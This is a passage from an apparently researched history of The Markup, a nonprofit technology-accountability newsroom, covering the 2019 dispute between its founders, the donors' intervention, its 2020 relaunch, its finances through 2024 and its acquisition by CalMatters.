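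The argument had some evidence behind it. Mother Jones had been making a similar case since 2016, asking supporters to think of journalism as they would of a university or a local hospital, and by August 2018 it had commitments for $20 million of a $25 million goal. But it was an established magazine appealing to people who already knew it. Economists would also see a weakness in Gardner's version, because if people benefit from an investigation whether or not they pay, each of them can leave the paying to others. Her argument explains why investigations need donors better than why any particular person would donate.

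Wikipedia could ask for money on pages that huge numbers of people were already using, but most of The Markup's readers would see its work on other sites. The Markup would have needed 115,000 donors a year, each giving $50, to cover $5.75 million a year. Earned income looked no easier, because advertising was ruled out and the stories were free to republish.

Donors who never read The Markup's stories can't judge whether they are careful and fair, so their gifts support its aim of holding technology companies to account. Seeking money from these donors gave Gardner a reason to present The Markup as a cause, which Angwin would accuse her of doing the following spring. If the tests took two years as planned and the money lasted four, Gardner would have about two more years to turn the best of them into enough income to replace Newmark's funding.

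## The founders' split, the relaunch and how long the money lasted, 2019 to 2026

The Markup missed its planned launch in early 2019, and by April the staff were preparing to launch in July. Gardner told CJR that Angwin should have hired seven people by December 2018 but had hired three. In April, Angwin had an editorial team of seven, but the founders had planned on 24. The reporter Adrianne Jeffries had joined only in March. Larson wrote that the newsroom had no finished stories in reserve, no agreed areas of coverage and no process for developing articles.

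By then the founders were barely working together. Gardner had kept notes of meetings since she joined, and shared them with CJR. She described day-long meetings spent arguing about things Angwin didn't want to do. According to the notes, Angwin asked Gardner in January 2019 to communicate with her only by email.

On 29 March Gardner asked Angwin to step down as editor-in-chief and write opinion columns. Gardner and Larson reminded her that Ezra Klein at Vox and Glenn Greenwald at The Intercept had also moved to other roles at outlets they co-founded. Angwin refused. She had described her plan to the donors and to the people she had hired, and she felt responsible to them for carrying it out.

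On Monday 22 April Angwin wrote to Newmark and urged him to intervene. That evening Gardner dismissed her by email, saying she had "lost confidence in your ability to serve as Editor in Chief". Larson became editor-in-chief.

Gardner and Larson met the staff the next day. According to a CNN report carried by WRAL TechWire, five of the seven then announced their resignations: Jon Keegan, Lauren Kirchner, Adrianne Jeffries, Leon Yin and Surya Mattu, who had followed Angwin from ProPublica. Some later accounts give a higher number; MediaPost's *Tech News Startup The Markup Reboots With Return Of EIC Julia Angwin*, for example, says nearly the entire editorial staff left. The other two, Madeleine Varner and Xavier Harding, had signed the staff's statement of support for Angwin and may have left later, but reports from that week name only five.

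### Advocacy or management

Angwin mainly accused Gardner of wanting to turn the newsroom into a campaign against technology companies. She told Newmark that Gardner wanted a "cause" rather than a "publication" and had removed every reference to investigative journalism from the newsroom's statement of editorial purpose. Gardner and Larson denied that the mission had changed. Gardner told CNN that the dismissal was "a personnel matter about leadership and management".

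Angwin's best evidence was a spreadsheet in which Gardner had rated job candidates. According to Angwin, Gardner asked candidates for their "take" on technology companies and gave higher ratings to more negative answers. Gardner sent the spreadsheet to CJR with the names removed. It had columns for candidates' views of the industry, their awards, their fame and whether they were "justice seeking". Another column rated their social class, from very poor to "super rich, super privileged", and Gardner noted beside it that she was guessing. Angwin said she had only just learned of the class ratings and was "horrified".

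Gardner replied that she had been looking for scepticism because much technology reporting repeats what companies say. She did rate people's attitudes to the industry in the spreadsheet, but a sceptical reporter and a hostile one could get the same rating. The "justice seeking" column fits Angwin's charge better, although many investigative reporters would also score well on it. CJR could not establish whether The Markup had hired any of the candidates.

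Angwin also told Newmark that Gardner had urged her to run headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire". Gardner did not deny using the phrase but said it came up in a broader discussion about being direct in headlines. Such a headline would have suited The Markup badly, because no dataset can test it. In her 2023 farewell letter in The Markup, Angwin gave a similar sentence, "Facebook is irredeemably bad", as her example of a claim that isn't a testable hypothesis.

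Angwin was less categorical when she spoke to CJR. She said she didn't know where the founders would have ended up on advocacy or neutrality, and that they might have compromised. So even by her account, Gardner was pushing for a change that the founders had not yet decided on. Gardner could also point out that the founders had promised in 2018 to "raise the cost of bad behavior", which already sounded like advocacy.

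Gardner criticized how Angwin did her job, saying she had resisted meetings and formal performance reviews and had spent almost a month of the first year away at conferences. Angwin admitted that she disliked meetings and had room to improve as a manager, but denied refusing the reviews. In the post that Roush excerpted, Larson wrote that Angwin had refused management training and coaching and "did not want any feedback". Angwin said she had read several of the management books Gardner recommended and had been corresponding with a coach since December.

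They also disagreed about the employment contract Angwin had wanted since 2018. Gardner said Angwin asked for three years' salary if The Markup dismissed her for any reason, a request Gardner called "ludicrous". At Angwin's 2021 salary, that would have been almost $900,000, a lot to ask of a start-up, though by then Angwin was negotiating with Gardner, who wanted her out of the job.

The staff sided with Angwin. In a statement published by CJR, they said she ran efficient meetings and had kept them on track for the July launch. Keegan said Angwin had not lobbied them to quit and that Larson's description did not match their experience. The staff were well placed to judge how Angwin edited and managed them, but they knew less about how the founders dealt with one another, and Jeffries had been at The Markup for only about six weeks. Larson had seen far more of the dispute and supported Gardner's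 account, but he had also just taken Angwin's job.

Both sides agreed that The Markup was late. It's harder to say how much of the delay was Angwin's fault, because the founders had given themselves only a few months to build a newsroom and Gardner was in charge of the whole organisation. The two explanations are compatible, because Gardner could have lost patience with Angwin as a manager while also wanting a more combative publication.

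Much of the record of the affair comes from CJR, which Newmark funded, and Nieman Lab, which Knight had funded. CJR gave Gardner's side in more detail than any other outlet, so its coverage does not obviously favour the editor Newmark later brought back.

### The donors intervene

Newmark at first declined to take a side. "Ethically I am obliged to keep my mouth shut," he told Axios (*Behind-the-scenes turmoil at Big Tech watchdog site The Markup*). More than 145 journalists and researchers signed a letter supporting Angwin. In an open letter excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2019), her supporters asked the original funders to investigate and said The Markup should not launch without her.

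On 24 April, two days after the dismissal, six donors announced that they would "reassess our support", as TheWrap (2019) reported. They were Newmark, the Knight, Ford and MacArthur foundations, the AI Initiative and the Open Society Foundations. The Open Society Foundations had not been among the donors named in 2018. The six described The Markup's mission as data-driven journalism about "the ethics and impact of technology on society". This wording was close to Angwin's and left out the "societal harms" mentioned in the 2018 mission statement. The Markup replied that it respected the donors' need to review the situation and was still interviewing and hiring.

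A month later, on 24 May, Newmark announced on Twitter that Gardner and Larson were "no longer with the Markup". Roush (2019), in *Angwin in talks to return to The Markup*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Newmark wanted Angwin back. Gardner and Larson declined to comment, Angwin referred questions to Newmark, and the Journal couldn't immediately reach him. It was therefore unclear who had made the decision and whether Gardner and Larson had resigned.

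Newmark had no formal power to dismiss anyone, but without his money Gardner and Larson would have had few reporters and almost no funds. He usually tried not to interfere after making a gift, but this time he announced who no longer worked at the newsroom. He had at least stepped in at the editor's request, and over the newsroom's leadership rather than a story. Still, the episode showed future editors how much the newsroom depended on him.

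The journalists kept working through the summer, often in Angwin's living room. On 6 August The Markup (2019) announced that she was back as editor-in-chief. The new staff list included all seven members of her team. Nabiha Syed, a media lawyer from BuzzFeed, became president, and Evelyn Larrubia, from the public radio programme Marketplace, became managing editor for investigations. The announcement described Angwin as the founder and did not mention Gardner or Larson.

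Knight, the second-largest donor in 2018, was missing from the August list of supporters, and The Markup did not explain why. A later donor page on The Markup includes Knight but gives no dates or amounts, so Knight may be listed only for its 2018 gift.

### Two leaders and a board

In the original structure, Gardner was Angwin's boss, and nobody supervised Gardner closely. In the new one, Angwin and Syed would each report to a new independent board, so neither could dismiss the other and a serious disagreement would go to people outside management. They were also paid almost equally. Angwin earned $200,092 in 2020 and Syed $200,036, according to the tax returns summarised in ProPublica's *Markup News Inc*.

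The Markup (2020) named seven directors the following February. The chair was David Boardman, a journalism dean who had edited The Seattle Times. The others included a former general counsel of The Wall Street Journal, a former deputy general counsel of Google, and Jason Yurasek, general counsel of Craig Newmark Philanthropies. The board was therefore independent of Angwin and Syed but not entirely of the largest donor. Yurasek had only one of the seven votes and left in January 2021, but the other directors were almost certainly mindful that he was the donor's lawyer.

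The Markup began publishing on 25 February 2020, about a year late, with a newsroom of 19. Its lead story, written with Consumer Reports, was about how Allstate adjusted its car insurance prices. The reporters analysed data on customers in Maryland and concluded that Allstate's algorithm produced a "suckers list" of big spenders who could be charged more. They published their data and code with more than 5,000 words on the method, as Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who's watching big tech?* (2020) describes. They had sent Allstate the analysis in November, because the subject of an investigation has the strongest motive to find mistakes in it. Allstate declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistics.

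The arrangement with two equal leaders lasted about two years. In April 2022, The Markup announced that Angwin would become editor-at-large and advise the board, and that Stephen Adler, a former editor-in-chief of Reuters, would be interim editor (The Markup, 2022). The tax return for that year lists Syed as chief executive. Angwin left in February 2023, while Sisi Wei was editor-in-chief.

### Income and spending, 2020 to 2023

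The Markup's own tax returns begin in 2020, after it had separated from NEO, its fiscal sponsor.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10,420,954 | $4,564,549 | $5,856,405 |
| 2021 | $6,862,028 | $5,719,713 | $6,998,720 |
| 2022 | $4,285,481 | $5,921,216 | $5,211,650 |
| 2023 | $4,306,050 | $5,622,602 | $3,895,098 |
| 2024 | $609,669 | $4,456,142 | $48,625 |

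The 2020 surplus equals the net assets at the end of that year, so the new company started with no net assets. Its revenue of $10.4 million probably included money that NEO had been holding. The returns leave out whatever The Markup spent in 2018 and 2019, and ProPublica's summaries do not separate Newmark's money from other gifts. These records are therefore not enough to determine when the founding $23 million ran out.

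The Markup spent an average of about $5.5 million a year from 2020 to 2023, roughly in line with the $5.75 million a year implied by Angwin's four-year estimate. Counted from the September 2018 announcement, the four years would have ended in September 2022. The Markup still had $5.2 million at the end of that year, but by then it had also raised money from other donors, and it had spent little on a full newsroom before 2020.

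Ford kept giving after the split, and MacArthur was still a supporter in 2024. The later donor page lists 33 supporters, compared with five donors in 2018. Three of them are companies: the software firm Basecamp, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the email service ProtonMail. Angwin had said in 2018 that The Markup would take no corporate money, so the newsroom had apparently relaxed that rule. DuckDuckGo's support is awkward because the company competes with Google, and The Markup spent nearly a year investigating how Google favoured its own products in search results. The page doesn't give the amount or date of DuckDuckGo's donation, and there is no sign that it influenced the story.

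Gardner had hoped to find a lasting source of income within about two years, but she was gone before The Markup published anything. Donations made up more than 99 per cent of revenue in every year from 2020 to 2023, and the returns list no earned income from programmes. The Markup's promise not to track its readers made fundraising harder, because Syed could not tell who opened its newsletter. It took five weeks to find an email provider that would send the newsletter without tracking. From 2022 on, The Markup spent more than it raised.

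### The CalMatters acquisition

Boardman had the idea of merging with CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California politics and policy. He suggested it to CalMatters' chief executive, Neil Chase, over drinks after a conference in 2023, according to Nieman Lab's *Seeking "innovative," "stable," and "interested"* (2024). Chase had The Markup's books checked and spoke to several of its funders. He liked that few of them already gave to CalMatters, since the combined newsroom could draw on two sets of donors.

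The two organisations announced the acquisition on 18 April 2024. CalMatters had 72 employees and The Markup had 28, and nobody was to lose a job. Chase told Axios that no money needed to change hands: "you merge the two checking accounts together, and you keep paying the salaries" (*California news nonprofit CalMatters acquires tech news nonprofit The Markup*, 2024). Syed left for another job that summer.

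Chase said the acquisition was not a rescue and that both organisations would have been fine alone. As the buyer he had reason to say so, but the accounts partly support him. At the end of 2023 The Markup had enough money to cover a deficit like that year's for about three more years if donations held up, or all its spending for about eight months if they stopped. It was not in immediate danger, but it had not replaced its founding gift with income that covered its costs.

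Net assets fell to $48,625 in 2024, probably in part because of a transfer to CalMatters, although ProPublica's summary does not itemise one. Salaries fell by 46 per cent that year, from $3.81 million to $2.05 million, while all other spending rose from $1.81 million to $2.41 million. Rent, benefits and similar costs would normally fall when staff move to another employer's payroll. If other spending had fallen as fast as salaries, it would have been about $1 million, leaving roughly $1.4 million for a transfer and the costs of the merger. A transfer cannot explain the whole fall in net assets, because the old company also paid salaries for part of the year and received very little new money, probably because donors had begun giving to CalMatters instead.

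### Newmark's assessment in 2026

Newmark welcomed the acquisition, saying in The Markup's announcement (2024) that the combined newsroom would "do deeper research and ask tougher questions". By January 2026 he had made journalism a secondary focus of his giving, behind cybersecurity and support for military families and veterans. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many of his efforts had achieved less than he wanted.

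After that remark, the Chronicle gave The Markup as an example, mentioning its early turmoil and its acquisition, which it misdated to 2025. The article does not quote Newmark calling The Markup a failure. Briefly's *Craig Newmark explains why he's pulling back on funding journalism* (2026) reproduces his post from the next day, in which he said his successes included Wikipedia, the journalism school named after him and The Forward, a Jewish news organisation. He left out The Markup, but he also left out ProPublica and most of the other newsrooms he had supported.

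Newmark was more specific in a Nieman Lab interview excerpted in Super Punch's *Craig Newmark explains why he's pulling back on funding journalism* (2026). He said he hadn't understood how much journalists needed to work on building an audience and marketing to it, or how few good journalists knew this. He was talking about journalism in general, but the point applies to The Markup, which expected little traffic of its own and had chosen not to track its readers.

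The Markup continued to publish within CalMatters. In December 2024, its staff wrote in *Our Real-World Impact In 2024* (2024) that the combined newsroom had three times as many reporters as The Markup had on its own. Nieman Lab's *The Daily Digest* (2026) for 7 January carried a story by The Markup's Colin Lecher about the California Courier, a news site that used the name of an established newspaper and did not disclose its apparent Republican ties.
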